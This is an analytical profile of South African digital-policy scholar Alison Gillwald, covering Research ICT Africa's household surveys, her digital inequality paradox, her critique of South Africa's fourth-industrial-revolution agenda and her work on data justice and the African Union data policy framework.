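# Alison Gillwald on AI Policy, Digital Inequality and Governance in Africa

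## From telecommunications regulation to measuring digital inequality, 1994 to 2018

Alison Gillwald is a South African scholar of digital policy and a former telecommunications regulator. She founded Research ICT Africa (RIA), a Cape Town think tank on digital policy and regulation, and led it until 2025 (ICT stands for information and communication technology). She has argued, first about mobile phones and later about AI, that new technology widens existing inequality unless governments first deal with underlying conditions such as the price of devices, the schooling needed to use them and the control of data. Much of her evidence comes from household surveys that RIA has run in African countries since 2007.

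Gillwald is no longer executive director of RIA, although her University of Cape Town staff page still lists her in that role. Pria Chetty, a technology law specialist, took over after a six-month handover, as the board announced in Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July* (2025). Gillwald gave up all executive functions but remains a Distinguished Fellow at RIA; her Tech Policy Press contributor page adds "Emeritus" to the title. She is also an adjunct professor at the university's Nelson Mandela School of Public Governance, where she runs a doctoral programme. She advised the South African government during its G20 presidency.

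### From regulator to researcher

Gillwald came to digital policy through broadcasting. Around South Africa's first democratic election in 1994, she sat on the advisory board of the commission responsible for fair media coverage of the parties. In 1995 she set up the policy department of the Independent Broadcasting Authority and coordinated its inquiry into public broadcasting, local content and cross-media ownership. President Mandela then appointed her to the founding council of the South African Telecommunications Regulatory Authority (SATRA), which she joined in 1997. SATRA had to implement the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which gave the sector its own regulator and opened the mobile market. In 1999 she founded the LINK Centre at the University of the Witwatersrand to train policymakers and regulators from across southern Africa.

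RIA's pages give different dates for when she founded it. A biography from Research ICT Africa describes it as a 30-year-old organisation, which would mean she founded it in the mid-1990s, before SATRA and the LINK Centre existed. The handover notice refers to her "more than two decades" of building it, and Research ICT Africa (2024) also counts two decades of research in its submission on the UN's Global Digital Compact. These point to the early 2000s, the date that fits the rest of her career.

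Gillwald continued to do government work. She gave technical assistance on SA Connect, the national broadband policy, and in 2013 became deputy chair of the ministerial council that advised on it. Planning for broadband requires knowing how many people are offline and why, but official statistics were poor sources for both.

### Counting people instead of SIM cards

Most figures on phone and internet use come from operators, who count active SIM cards, but in a prepaid market one person may hold several. *Access and Affordability in Africa* (Chair and Rey Moreno, 2018) compares operators' counts with survey responses in seven countries. At most 87% of people in any of these countries told interviewers they owned a phone, while operators counted as many as 147 SIMs per 100 people. Prepaid records also can't be used to measure gender, age or income, as a TechCentral article on the surveys explains.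 They also omit people without a SIM, the group policymakers most need to hear from.

AfriSIG's *After Access 2022-2023* (2024), a set of slides on RIA's fourth round of demand-side surveys, describes how the surveys work. Interviewers work in sampled enumeration areas, the small districts that census offices use. In each country they visit at least 1,000 households and interview one randomly chosen person over fifteen in each. Interviewing whoever opens the door would over-represent people who are at home during the day, who are less likely to have a job. A parallel survey covers at least 499 businesses of up to ten employees in the same areas. Interviewers ask about devices, internet use, what people do online and what holds them back, and they ask people who are offline why.

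A random sample of 1,000 people gives a national percentage a margin of error of about three points, since 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) is roughly 0.03. The 2017–18 survey round reported the same margin. For a subgroup of 100 people the margin grows to about ten points, and clustering interviews in a limited number of districts widens it further. This is awkward for RIA because its most distinctive claims are about subgroups, such as poor rural women with little schooling.

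### Four rounds and a fifth under way

RIA ran its first surveys in 2007/8 and found very little internet use anywhere. By 2011/12, internet use was 15.5% across ten countries, according to *Internet going mobile*, a paper on that year's surveys, and the phone had replaced the computer as the way people got online.

The 2017–18 round, by then called After Access, was part of a wider project in Africa, Asia and Latin America. When Chair and Rey Moreno described the project, its researchers had interviewed 28,900 people aged 15 to 65 face to face in 16 countries. In *After Access 2018*, Gillwald and Mothobi (2019) reported on ten African countries. South Africa was the only one with more than half its population online. Lesotho stood at 31%, Senegal at 30%, Nigeria at 29% and Mozambique at 10%, with Rwanda just below 10%. Economists often treat 20% as the level at which broadband starts to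 lift growth across an economy. Gillwald and Mothobi used that threshold but sensibly warned that the research behind it comes from rich countries with always-on connections, while many Africans counted as users buy a little data at a time.

The relative gap in internet use between men and women ran from 12% in South Africa to 60% in Rwanda. The urban–rural gap was wider, at 34% in South Africa and 84% in Tanzania.

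In Mozambique, 76% of non-users said they were offline because they could not afford a device that connects to the internet, as did 64% in Tanzania. In Ghana and Nigeria, the most common reason was not knowing what the internet was, which applied to 40% of non-users or slightly more. (The executive summary describes these figures as shares of internet users, which is evidently an error.) Lack of network coverage was a serious obstacle outside the main towns in Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda.

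Research ICT Africa (RIA) surveyed South Africa, Nigeria, Uganda, Ethiopia, Kenya, Ghana and Tanzania in 2022–23 and found that 38% of people had internet access. Lack of skills or awareness now held back 48% of respondents. Almost all internet users were on social media, but fewer than one in five did any online work. *After Access 2022* (2025), which RIA published after Gillwald had left the directorship, reported that income and education were again the main drivers of access in Kenya, and that younger women there were ahead of younger men.

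Those figures are now out of date. Afrobarometer's *Africans increasingly online but digital safety remains low* (2026) reports that, on average across 38 countries in 2024/25, half of adults used the internet at least a few times a week and another 10% used it less often. These countries differ from RIA's seven, so growth explains only part of the difference between RIA's 38% and Afrobarometer's 60%.

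The newest round of the After Access survey covers Kenya, last surveyed in 2022, and Rwanda, not surveyed since 2018. It is the first to include a set of questions on AI, which ask how often people use it, what they use it for, how competent they think they are, and how they expect it to affect jobs and productivity. A new question on occupation will allow comparisons across the labour market. According to Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026), interviewers had finished in Kenya by June 2026 and were still working in Rwanda, and the organisation promised to make the data public later that year.

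A household sample should be useful here, because existing figures on AI use in Africa are hard to reconcile. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings* puts monthly use in Kenya at 97.5%, the highest in the world, but that is a share of people already online. Microsoft estimates that 23.1% of South Africa's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, IT-Online reported, while a Google and Ipsos survey covered by iAfrica found that 70% of the country's adults had used a chatbot. The first figure covers a single quarter and the second counts anyone who has ever used a chatbot, which may explain some of the threefold difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

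### Lesotho: 90% coverage, 30% use

Lesotho, a mountainous country of about two million people, best shows what such a survey adds. By 2016 its operators, with help from a public fund, had extended mobile networks to more than 90% of the population. But Mothobi and Gillwald (2017), in *Low internet penetration despite 90% 3G coverage in Lesotho*, found that 30% used the internet and that 83% of people in rural areas did not.

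Their figures show roughly how the other 60 points break down. About 79% of people had a mobile phone. Of those, 46% had a smartphone, or about 36% of the population. The step from any phone to a smartphone therefore accounts for more than 40 of the 60 points, and the step from smartphone to internet use for only a few. The steps do not nest perfectly, since 14% of internet users went online some other way, but their relative sizes are clear enough.

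More than 40% of non-users named the price of a device as a deterrent, and 23% gave the price of data as their main reason. A gigabyte cost $9.30, compared with $1.24 in Egypt, the cheapest of 49 African countries. Mothobi and Gillwald blamed weak competition. Vodacom had around 76% of the market and its only rival had the rest. That gives a Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (the sum of the squared market shares) of about 0.63, where 1 is a monopoly. When the rival began selling data in early 2016, Vodacom cut its price for a gigabyte from 220 maloti to 100 within months, but a year later the price had risen to 125.

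Competition lowers prices, at least for a while, but it is less certain that lower prices bring people online. Mothobi and Gillwald pointed to Uganda and Tanzania as poorer countries with more competitors and greater penetration. Their next survey did not support that comparison for internet use, which was below 20% in both countries and above 20% in Lesotho. A gigabyte cost a quarter as much in Tanzania as in Lesotho, but most Tanzanians had no device that could use it.

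Mothobi and Gillwald wanted regulated wholesale access so that new providers could compete. They also wanted free public Wi-Fi in government buildings, because even prices that only covered costs would be too high for many Basotho. But free Wi-Fi helps only people who own a suitable device. On the 2017 figures, it could have brought online at most the roughly 10% of the population who had a smartphone but did not use it to go online, though it could also have let existing users do more. The other people who were offline lacked a suitable handset or schooling. Among people who had not finished primary school, 35% had no mobile phone of any kind, compared with under 4% of those with tertiary education.

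Wider coverage also contributed to the rise in internet use. In 2016, some districts of Lesotho had only one 4G base station. More recent figures from the Internet Society put 4G coverage at 96% and internet use at 47%. Faster networks spread in the same years as use rose, but these totals don't show how much of the rise they caused.

### The digital inequality paradox

A few months before the Lesotho study, Gillwald had set out the general argument in *Beyond Access* (2017), a paper for the Global Commission on Internet Governance, an international panel led by the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt. She argued that networks are necessary but not sufficient, because many people within reach of one cannot afford to use it or cannot use it well. Broadband policy therefore has to stimulate demand as well as build supply.

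Within the same year, the claim that the gap persists became a claim that it grows. In June, Research ICT Africa told a UN summit in its statement *World summit on the information society 2017* (2017) that rising access and use amplify digital inequality, and named AI among the technologies to come. A talk in September used the label "connectivity paradox", which later became the digital inequality paradox. GISWatch's 2024 chapter *From “digital divide” to “digital equality”* gives the fullest definition, that inequality increases as more people come online and some of them put digital services to productive use.

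When phones carried only voice and text, the divide was between people who had one and people who did not. Each later technology, from smartphones to broadband to AI, benefits people with money and skills more than those without. A farmer who buys a few megabytes of data a week is better off than before but has still fallen further behind a firm that runs on cloud software. In *Addressing SA’s extreme digital inequality*, an article on South Africa's plans for a "fourth industrial revolution", Gillwald (2019) applied the same reasoning to AI, which she expected to worsen inequality within and between nations.

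Do the surveys bear this out? Gillwald and Mothobi wrote in 2019 that their results showed new technologies "simply amplify existing inequalities" in the absence of other policies. One round of interviews cannot show that. Amplification is a change over time, and a single round only measures how large the gaps are. The slides on the fourth round do offer a series for five countries:

| Country | Gender gap in access, 2012 | 2018 | 2022 | Urban–rural gap, 2012 | 2018 | 2022 |
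|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 91% | 41% | 27% | 78% | 76% | 42% |
| Kenya | 60% | 36% | 23% | −1% | 146% | 58% |
| South Africa | 36% | 16% | 2% | 57% | 45% | 23% |
| Nigeria | 48% | 59% | 54% | 40% | 74% | 75% |
| Uganda | 116% | 29% | 57% | 125% | 148% | 110% |

(Values above 100% are possible only if the lower group's rate is the denominator, so these figures should not be mixed with those in the 2019 report.)

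Both gaps shrank in Ghana and South Africa as more people came online, but grew in Nigeria. The Ugandan and Kenyan figures fluctuate so much that sampling error or a change of method is a more likely explanation than social change. Rural Kenyans, for example, are unlikely to have matched city dwellers in 2012 and then fallen so far behind by 2018. The paradox therefore does not hold as a general rule for access alone.

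The gender gap in internet use can shrink in relative terms while growing in percentage points. If 20% of men and 10% of women are online at first, and 55% and 40% later, the relative gap falls from 100% to about 38%, but the difference grows from 10 to 15 percentage points. The same survey can therefore be used to claim that inequality rose or that it fell. The choice of measure hardly matters in South Africa, where a 2% relative gap with 70% of the population online is little more than one percentage point.

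Gillwald's better defence is that the paradox was always about use. People may be equally connected and still benefit very unequally. The low figures for online work and government services in 2022 are consistent with that, as is the finding in the title of Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025). But uneven participation again describes the gap at one point in time. To show that the gap in productive use is widening, RIA would need to ask the same questions about work, income and services over several survey rounds and break down the answers by class.

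Establishing cause is harder still, because After Access interviews a new cross-section each time and so cannot compare a person's earnings before and after getting online. Education and internet use rise together, but Mothobi and Gillwald conceded in the Lesotho study that the causality is less clear. Schooling may create demand for the internet, the internet may improve schooling and incomes, or both. A single round can still rule out some explanations. For example, if most people live within reach of a signal and most of those people are offline, lack of signal is not what keeps them offline.

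Long interviews can get closer to the reasons. RIA's separate gender study, which ITU's *Beyond the Access Gap* describes, drew on more than 1,000 such interviews in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda, and found women rationing data and husbands controlling the household phone. A stronger test of the paradox would track the same households while cheap handsets or faster networks reached some districts earlier than others. For AI, researchers cannot yet measure even the trend. The answers from Kenya and Rwanda will be a first measurement, and researchers will need a second round in the same countries to see whether the gap between users is growing.

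## The fourth industrial revolution debate and early African AI research, 2019 to 2022

In 2019 Gillwald used her argument about unequal use to criticise her own government, which had adopted the "fourth industrial revolution" (4IR) as its route to growth. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, had popularised the phrase in a 2016 book of that title to describe the changes that AI, robotics and related technologies would bring. South Africa's governing party, the African National Congress, adopted the idea at its next national conference, and it soon appeared regularly in the president's speeches.

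### The presidential commission

President Cyril Ramaphosa promised a commission on the fourth industrial revolution in February 2019, and on 9 April he named its 30 members. He chaired it, and his deputy was Tshilidzi Marwala, an engineer specialising in AI who ran the University of Johannesburg. The commission's task, according to the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa appoints Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution*, was to find policies and plans that would make the country "a competitive global player".

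The Presidency's *Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, the official list of members and their employers, labels 12 of the 30 members "private sector". They came from companies such as the mobile operator Vodacom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the broadcaster MultiChoice and the consultancy Accenture. The rest included academics, officials of state bodies and one trade unionist. Gillwald is not on the list. Despite her years as a regulator and government adviser, she wrote about the 4IR as an outside critic.

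### Gillwald's case against the 4IR agenda

Gillwald made her case in newspaper and online articles between July and October 2019. *4IR in SA is too important to remain the domain of the elite* (Gillwald, 2019) sets out her central claim that AI, blockchain and drones do not inherently produce growth, jobs or a better deal for the poor. Computers and the internet had not reliably raised wages or productivity either, unless governments and firms also made other changes. The rest of her argument applied her digital inequality paradox to a particular government's plans.

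Gillwald argued that the government had embraced the 4IR because South Africa had not funded research into the digital future it wanted, so it adopted the Forum's blueprint, which was written for business. She called the 4IR one of the most successful lobbying instruments big capital had ever had. In *Fourth Industrial Revolution no quick fix* (Gillwald, 2019), she added that the Forum had ignored an older and richer literature on technological change, from Nikolai Kondratiev's work in the 1920s on long waves of capitalism to Joseph Schumpeter's "creative destruction".

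The origin of the label "fourth industrial revolution" (4IR) does not make it wrong, so this part of Gillwald's case would be weak on its own. Her best evidence was a report that Accenture, the World Economic Forum's partner on the subject, had prepared for South Africa's communications department. It forecast that 4IR technologies could bring the country five trillion rand in social and economic value over ten years, about as much as the economy produced in a year, and create a net four million jobs. In July Gillwald complained that the report gave no sources or method for these figures. In August she wrote more precisely that the report cited a method developed by the Forum and Accenture but did not explain it or show any workings. The department nevertheless released the report as a government document.

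She then compared the forecast with South Africa's actual economy. About 700,000 young people entered the job market each year, and one estimate she cited was that absorbing them would require economic growth of around 10%. Forecasters expected 1.5% in 2019 and 2.1% by 2021. The economy had added an average of 270,000 to 300,000 jobs, apparently per year, over the previous five years.

Gillwald's figures allow a further calculation that she did not make. Four million jobs in a decade is 400,000 a year. If Accenture meant all the jobs the economy would create, employers would have to beat their recent pace by a third to a half for ten years, which is ambitious but not absurd. If it meant jobs on top of the recent pace, the total would be close to 700,000 a year, enough to absorb nearly every new entrant. On the estimate Gillwald used, that would take growth several times faster than anyone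 was predicting. Her check does not refute the forecast on either reading, but it shows that the forecast's plausibility depends heavily on which jobs Accenture was counting, and a reader could not tell that without the workings.

Gillwald also objected that the commission was starting from scratch. South Africa had recently spent six years on an integrated white paper on information and communications policy, which the government had yet to carry out. The commission was now setting up similar working groups, led by similar business leaders. In an October article that TechCentral republished, she listed what earlier policies had left undone. Connections for public buildings were five years overdue, the release of high-demand radio spectrum (the frequencies that mobile operators need for faster networks) had been stalled for a decade, and the switch from analogue to digital television had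 been under way for two decades. None of this work depended on a new industrial revolution, but she did not think AI should wait until it was finished. She wrote that the country had to deal with old and new problems at the same time and needed private investment for both.

Her last complaint was that the state funded science and engineering generously but put no public money into independent research on digital policy. Its main research council owned what she described as the world's largest 3D printer. Data collected at public expense generally stayed unpublished. When challenged on this, a senior official conceded the point but said a new World Economic Forum centre at the same research council would solve the problem. Gillwald had an interest here, since RIA did the kind of research she wanted the state to pay for. But the Accenture report supports her argument, because a government with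 its own analysts and open data could have tested the figure of four million jobs before endorsing it.

### What the commission said in reply

In Brookings' *A national strategy for harnessing the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Ramaphosa argued that new technology would let Africa "leapfrog" outdated processes, as mobile money had already done in several large markets. He promised to retrain workers, protect people from possible harm from automation, and ensure that the benefits reached everyone and "not a select few". Marwala wanted South Africans to build the technologies as well as use them, according to IOL's *Fourth industrial revolution presidential commission hands over landmark report to Ramaphosa*. By the time the commission handed over its report in August 2020, the pandemic had made the argument more urgent, and Ramaphosa spoke of the 4IR "as a pivot for economic recovery", as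 SAnews' *President Ramaphosa receives report on 4IR* (2020) reported.

The government gazetted the findings that October as the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020), along with a much longer diagnostic report. The commissioners used history to support the timing argument. They wrote that coming late to the first three industrial revolutions had held back South Africa's growth, since it got steam some sixty years after Britain and the internet about seven years after it began elsewhere. They argued that the country must not miss the fourth.

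Gillwald had already replied to this, arguing that earlier industrial revolutions mainly served the owners of capital, even if wider benefits followed. An early start may make a country richer without determining who in the country gains. The commissioners partly agreed, since they also blamed the country's poverty on its history of exclusion.

They conceded much of Gillwald's central claim. They described robotics and AI "not as panaceas but as optional pieces to a broader puzzle", and warned that without a suitable response the 4IR "could make things worse" in a country with so much poverty and unemployment. They invoked the "Matthew effect", the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the way an early advantage grows over time, which is close to Gillwald's paradox. They also wrote that tax avoidance by technology companies was increasing inequality "within and between nations", a phrase Gillwald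 had used about the technologies themselves.

They also accepted much of her account of the country's starting point. They used the same growth figures, 1.5% and 2.1%. They put internet access at 54% of the population, compared with 96% in Germany, and said that the country still lacked basics from earlier industrial revolutions, such as a power supply without planned blackouts. They wanted affordable broadband for all and faster release of spectrum, and quoted a draft World Bank assessment that blamed the state for delays. The regulator finally auctioned the spectrum in March 2022.

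The commission's response on local evidence was weaker. One of its eight major recommendations was that the National Research Foundation, which distributes state research grants, should adopt data policy as a major theme. Elsewhere, the commission proposed that the state release anonymised datasets so that others could help solve public problems. Both measures would have helped, but Gillwald had asked for more, including regular collection of digital data within the national statistical system and public money for universities to build policy research across disciplines.

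The commission did least to reduce the dependence on outside forecasts. Its outlook for jobs came from a World Economic Forum report, which estimated that 75 million jobs worldwide might be disrupted by 2022 while 133 million new roles emerged. The commissioners expected losses to come first and called for social protection, but they had no comparable estimate for South Africa. They also thanked two universities and the two largest mobile operators, MTN and Vodacom, for contributing resources to their work. A public inquiry into digital policy therefore relied partly on companies with a direct stake in the result, though this does not prove that the operators shaped the findings. Accenture, whose forecast had been the main target of Gillwald's criticism, also had a seat on the commission.

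The long report also has quality problems. It gives agriculture's share of the economy as 16% in one place and under 5% in another. Some passages read as if someone had run another document through a synonym tool. The official announcement referred to opportunities presented by the digital industrial revolution, which became "the open doors exhibited by the current modern upheaval" in the diagnostic report. The country's official languages became "legitimate dialects". These errors do not invalidate the recommendations, but they are hard to reconcile with a claim of extensive research.

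Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, later raised a more radical objection. In *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’* (2023), he collected the technologies associated with the 4IR on more than 320 websites and in about 150 journal articles, then traced the history of the most common ones. AI research dates from the 1950s, the first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in 1961, and engineers had connected a drinks machine to a network by the early 1980s. Moll concluded that these technologies had all evolved gradually from the computer revolution of the last century.

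However, a technology's long history is poor evidence against a revolution. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for decades before they transformed industry. Moll also finished the article before chatbots brought AI to a mass public. Gillwald's argument is safer because it doesn't depend on calling the change a fourth industrial revolution. She expected AI to disrupt economies unevenly. If AI turns out to be more powerful than the Forum predicted in 2016, who can use it productively will matter more.

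### AI4D Africa and the donors

In August 2019, Gillwald wrote that international donors were diverting money from research on digital inclusion to AI, robotics and blockchain, although many African countries had fewer than one in five people online. In October she said that the shift had left critical work on affordable access, education and digital skills "stranded".

In 2020, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a state body that funds research in poorer countries, and the Swedish aid agency Sida launched Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D Africa). They planned it for four years, with a budget of 20 million Canadian dollars. The programme supported university AI laboratories, doctoral scholarships and policy research, and RIA became part of it. The British government later joined IDRC in funding an expanded programme.

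RIA's main role was to host the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which studied how African governments were using and regulating the technology. Rachel Adams, a South African researcher on AI and human rights, directed the observatory and led its most ambitious project, the Global Index on Responsible AI. Researchers in each country gather evidence for the index on 19 topics, such as data protection, labour rights and bias. For each topic, they record whether the government has a policy or law, whether it has acted, and what universities, companies and civil society are doing. The first edition, published in June 2024, covered 138 countries. By then Adams had founded the Global Center on AI Governance, which now runs the index.

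Gillwald directed RIA while it hosted this work, so she shares responsibility for accepting the funding and hosting the project. Adams led the observatory and the index, so their findings should not be attributed to Gillwald.

To some extent, Gillwald had little choice about the shift she had complained of. By her own account, public-interest research in South Africa had always depended on the "vagaries of donor funding", and an organisation without state support has to work on what its funders will pay for. RIA used AI money to study governance and rights, which was closer to her agenda than a grant to build drones would have been. IDRC had also been a main funder of the After Access surveys, so the choice was partly between two programmes of the same donor.

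None of this disproves her complaint, which was about how donors divided their money as a whole. RIA's last two survey rounds each covered fewer African countries than the one before, which may reflect shrinking funds for measuring basic access. But the pandemic, rising fieldwork costs or a plan to add countries later could also explain the decline. Budgets showing what each donor spent on inclusion and on AI before and after 2019 would show whether she was right.

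An index of laws and policies can show that a government has an AI strategy, but only surveys of people can show whether a shopkeeper in Kisumu can use an AI system to earn more. The AI questions in RIA's newest survey round combine the two research agendas, though they do not make up for the countries the survey no longer covers.

### The draft AI policy of 2026

Gillwald's point about evidence has become stronger since 2019. The South African government published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April because some of its references were invented.

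The draft policy's fault is in one respect worse than the one she had found in the Accenture report. Accenture's readers could see that the workings were missing, whereas the draft policy presented what looked like evidence, and its readers discovered the problem only if they tried to look it up. In both cases the government put its name to a document whose basis its officials had evidently not checked.

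Adams defended the substance of the draft, which is fair, because an invented reference does not make the proposal it supports a bad one. A rule on how public bodies may use AI can stand on legal or moral grounds without any citation. But a claim about how many jobs AI will create, or which regulations have worked elsewhere, is only as reliable as its source. Officials have to find real evidence for such claims or drop them, rather than just replace the footnotes.

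This takes time, especially in a country that has spent little on the research it now needs. By September 2026, the redraft looked likely to be delayed until March 2027, almost eight years after Ramaphosa appointed his commission.

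## Data justice and the African Union's data policy, 2020 to 2026

In the early 2020s Gillwald began to criticize imported rules as well as imported forecasts. She worked mainly through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body with expert working groups, launched in 2020. With Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University, she led its project on data justice, the view that data rules should distribute power, benefits and harms fairly among groups as well as protect individual privacy.

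Gillwald co-wrote two of the project's publications from November 2022. Kelle Howson, a senior research associate at RIA, was lead author of the first, a primer on social justice, according to Research ICT Africa's *Putting data justice into practice* (2022). Gillwald and Howson wrote the second, a policy brief, with Parminder Jeet Singh and Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, an Indian research group. Murdick contributed to both.

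### The case against copying European rules

Many countries model their data laws on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over information that identifies them. In *A Primer on Data and Social Justice*, Howson and Gillwald (2022) accepted that personal data needs special protection but argued that privacy law leaves out most of the value of data and much of the harm. One person's records are worth little to a company, but millions of records can train an AI system, and privacy law mostly doesn't apply once the names are removed. Data can also be used to harm people as a group. Howson and Gillwald gave the example of menstrual-tracking apps, whose data could help to restrict women's reproductive rights.

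They also cited UN figures from 2019 in which the United States and China accounted for 90% of the market value of the 70 largest platforms, Europe for 4%, and Africa and Latin America together for 1%. Europe's small share fits their point that privacy law does not spread the gains from data, but it is weak evidence because the GDPR had applied for only about a year by then.

Howson and Gillwald were more critical of voluntary ethics codes for AI, repeating a common complaint about their "overall toothlessness". In *Data Justice Policy Brief*, Gillwald, Howson and colleagues (2022) accepted that codes can complement enforceable law, but warned that companies can use them to avoid accountability where no such law exists. The people an AI system affects usually have little part in writing the code and no way to enforce it.

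European-style laws also depend on working democracies and capable institutions. A right to complain is of little use where there is no regulator or people don't know they have it. Gillwald and her co-authors argued that exporting the GDPR to such places had created a hierarchy, with better protection in rich countries than elsewhere. In April 2026, *Data Governance Across Africa*, a dashboard from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, listed 44 African countries with data protection laws but only 37 with a working authority, so at least seven had a law and no working authority to enforce it. The count does not measure how well the other authorities work.

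Being missing from the data causes a different problem. Facial recognition software trained on too few pictures of black women recognises them less reliably, which is serious if the police use it. In Africa, the people most likely to be missing are those RIA's surveys found to be offline. But collecting more data about poor people also makes them easier to watch. Howson and Gillwald wanted people to have a right to be represented fairly in data and a right to stay out of it. They left the choice to the communities concerned but did not settle who speaks for a community.

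### From a research project to ten recommendations

The idea of data justice dates from the mid-2010s. The scholar Linnet Taylor defined it in 2017 as "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented and treated" because of the data they produce. GPAI's project, which began in 2021, was meant to make the idea usable. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reviewed the research and wrote guides for policymakers, developers and communities. According to the institute's *Widening approaches to data justice research and practice*, twelve partner organisations took part.

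One of the partners was CIPESA, a digital policy organisation based in Uganda. For CIPESA's *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), its researchers consulted 25 people, including academics and lawyers, from what they counted as 11 African countries, although their list names Uganda twice. Gillwald and her co-authors complained that the writers of ethics codes generally consult only experts, and that complaint partly applies to a consultation this small.

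The brief makes ten recommendations. Governments should base data law on the rights of communities as well as individuals, involve affected communities in designing data systems, and adapt general rules to local conditions. They should widen access to skills, connectivity, computing power and data. They should stop dominant platforms from hoarding data, and support data trusts and cooperatives, which manage data on behalf of a group. Countries should have sovereignty over their data but cooperate on cross-border problems, and governments should not use sovereignty to justify suppressing dissent. Platform workers should be able to take their ratings to another platform and share in the value of their data. Companies and public bodies should disclose what data they collect and how their algorithms use it. Both individuals and groups should be able to seek redress.

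The most distinctive proposal is a collective right to benefit from data. European law already lets a ride-hailing driver download personal records from a platform, but one driver's records are of little use on their own. The records of all the drivers in a city might be enough to start a rival service. The benefit is hard to divide because the platform, the drivers and the passengers all help to produce the data. Gillwald and her co-authors acknowledged that the size and nature of each contribution matter, but gave no method for weighing them.

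### A hypothetical lender

A hypothetical lender in Kenya illustrates what these rules would add. It scores applicants from their mobile-money records, using a model that a foreign company trained on people with monthly salaries. The lender receives applications from 1,000 salaried workers and 1,000 farmers, and 90% of each group would repay. The farmers earn most of their income after the harvest, and the model gives them lower scores because of the months when they earn little. It rejects 400 farmers but only 100 salaried workers. If the rejected farmers are as likely to repay as the other farmers, 360 of the 400 would have repaid.

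Consent rules govern whether the lender may obtain a farmer's records and what it may use them for. Related privacy rights let her see the records and correct mistakes. But her records are accurate, and she probably consented by tapping a button under a long legal text. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions and lets people contest them. Even so, she can see only her own refusal, and detecting the unfairness requires comparing the results for the two groups.

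Access rules could let a farmers' cooperative or a university safely use pooled repayment records to test the model or help a local company build a better one. Competition rules could stop a mobile-money operator with its own lending business from keeping those records from rivals. Redress rules could let the rejected farmers bring a single complaint and have the lender review all their cases.

These rules also have drawbacks. A pool of financial records is an attractive target for thieves, and people can sometimes be identified from their records even after their names are removed. The lender may also have a legitimate reason for caution, because one drought could stop many farmers from repaying at once, even if their average record is as good as that of salaried workers. A fair test of the model would have to account for this risk.

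### The African Union's framework

The African Union had adopted much of this thinking before the GPAI brief appeared. In 2021 its commission asked RIA to help develop a continental data policy, with support from the German development agency GIZ, according to Research ICT Africa's *African Union Data Policy Framework*. RIA gave technical assistance to a task team the commission had convened. The World Bank, the EU, several UN bodies and the mobile operators' association GSMA also contributed. The AU's Executive Council endorsed the resulting *AU Data Policy Framework* in February 2022. Gillwald directed RIA at the time, but the framework is an official AU document, and its individual passages should not be attributed to her.

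The framework's drafters cited the GPAI project in their section on data justice. Nine months later, Gillwald and her co-authors quoted that section in a brief as an example of data justice entering policy. RIA contributed to both texts, so their agreement is not independent support for the idea. Gillwald and her co-authors also thought the framework needed to be clearer about collective and economic rights.

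The African Union's Data Policy Framework treats data as an economic resource as well as something to protect. Many people can use the same data without using it up, so restricting access can waste it. But raw data has little value until someone processes it and combines it with other data, which takes skills, computing power and compatible formats. The framework therefore recommends that governments publish more of their own data, coordinate competition, trade and tax policy, and limit the use of copyright and trade secrets to control data.

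Some of their evidence for the gains is poor. They reported that a tool using open data on medicine prices had helped Namibia save one billion US dollars a year on a single drug, nifedipine. That would be close to a tenth of the country's economic output, so the figure is almost certainly wrong.

### Borders, storage and European law

The drafters compared three ways of governing personal data that leaves a country:

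| Approach | Examples | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | United States, Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation | Few approvals in advance, with voluntary industry standards | No guaranteed minimum of protection |
| Conditional | European Union | Data can leave once set safeguards are in place | Compliance costs and delays to trade |
| Limited | China, Russia | Government approves transfers and may require local storage | Strict approvals hold up transfers |

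They formally left the choice to each country, but their recommendations mostly describe the conditional approach. They wanted independent data protection authorities, minimum standards for transfers, and common African criteria for deciding whether another country's protection is adequate. The EU also uses adequacy as its test. The corrective powers they proposed for regulators, which range from warnings to bans on processing data, follow parts of Article 58 of the GDPR almost word for word.

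This borrowing complicates the criticism of European rules but does not contradict it, because Gillwald objected to applying such rules unchanged. The African drafters added a good deal on competition, public data and economic rights, and they did not copy the EU's special property right in databases. But they copied the powerful data protection authority most closely, and it depends on institutions that Howson and Gillwald said many poorer countries lack.

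The drafters were wary of data localisation laws, which require companies to store data inside the country. They argued that security depends on rules and technical safeguards rather than on where data is stored. Many countries also lack enough data centres, and keeping duplicate copies is expensive for local firms. The drafters accepted that some kinds of data might justify local storage, but wanted governments to assess the risks first.

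Political opinion has since moved towards local control. At a UN conference in Morocco in April 2026, policymakers and technology leaders called for African data to be stored, processed and governed within the continent, as allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026) reported. This is compatible with the framework if countries share regional data centres, but if each government insists on its own, that would break up the single African market that the framework's drafters wanted to build.

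The case for harmonised rules is that most African markets are too small to support many data businesses. A Ghanaian company could serve Kenyans more cheaply if it didn't have to comply with a second set of laws. But common rules would also help the largest foreign platforms, which already operate across the continent. At a forum covered in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance*, Kojo Boakye of Meta argued for greater harmonisation through the AU framework and warned against over-regulation. Harmonisation would therefore serve Gillwald's aims only if strong competition rules came with it.

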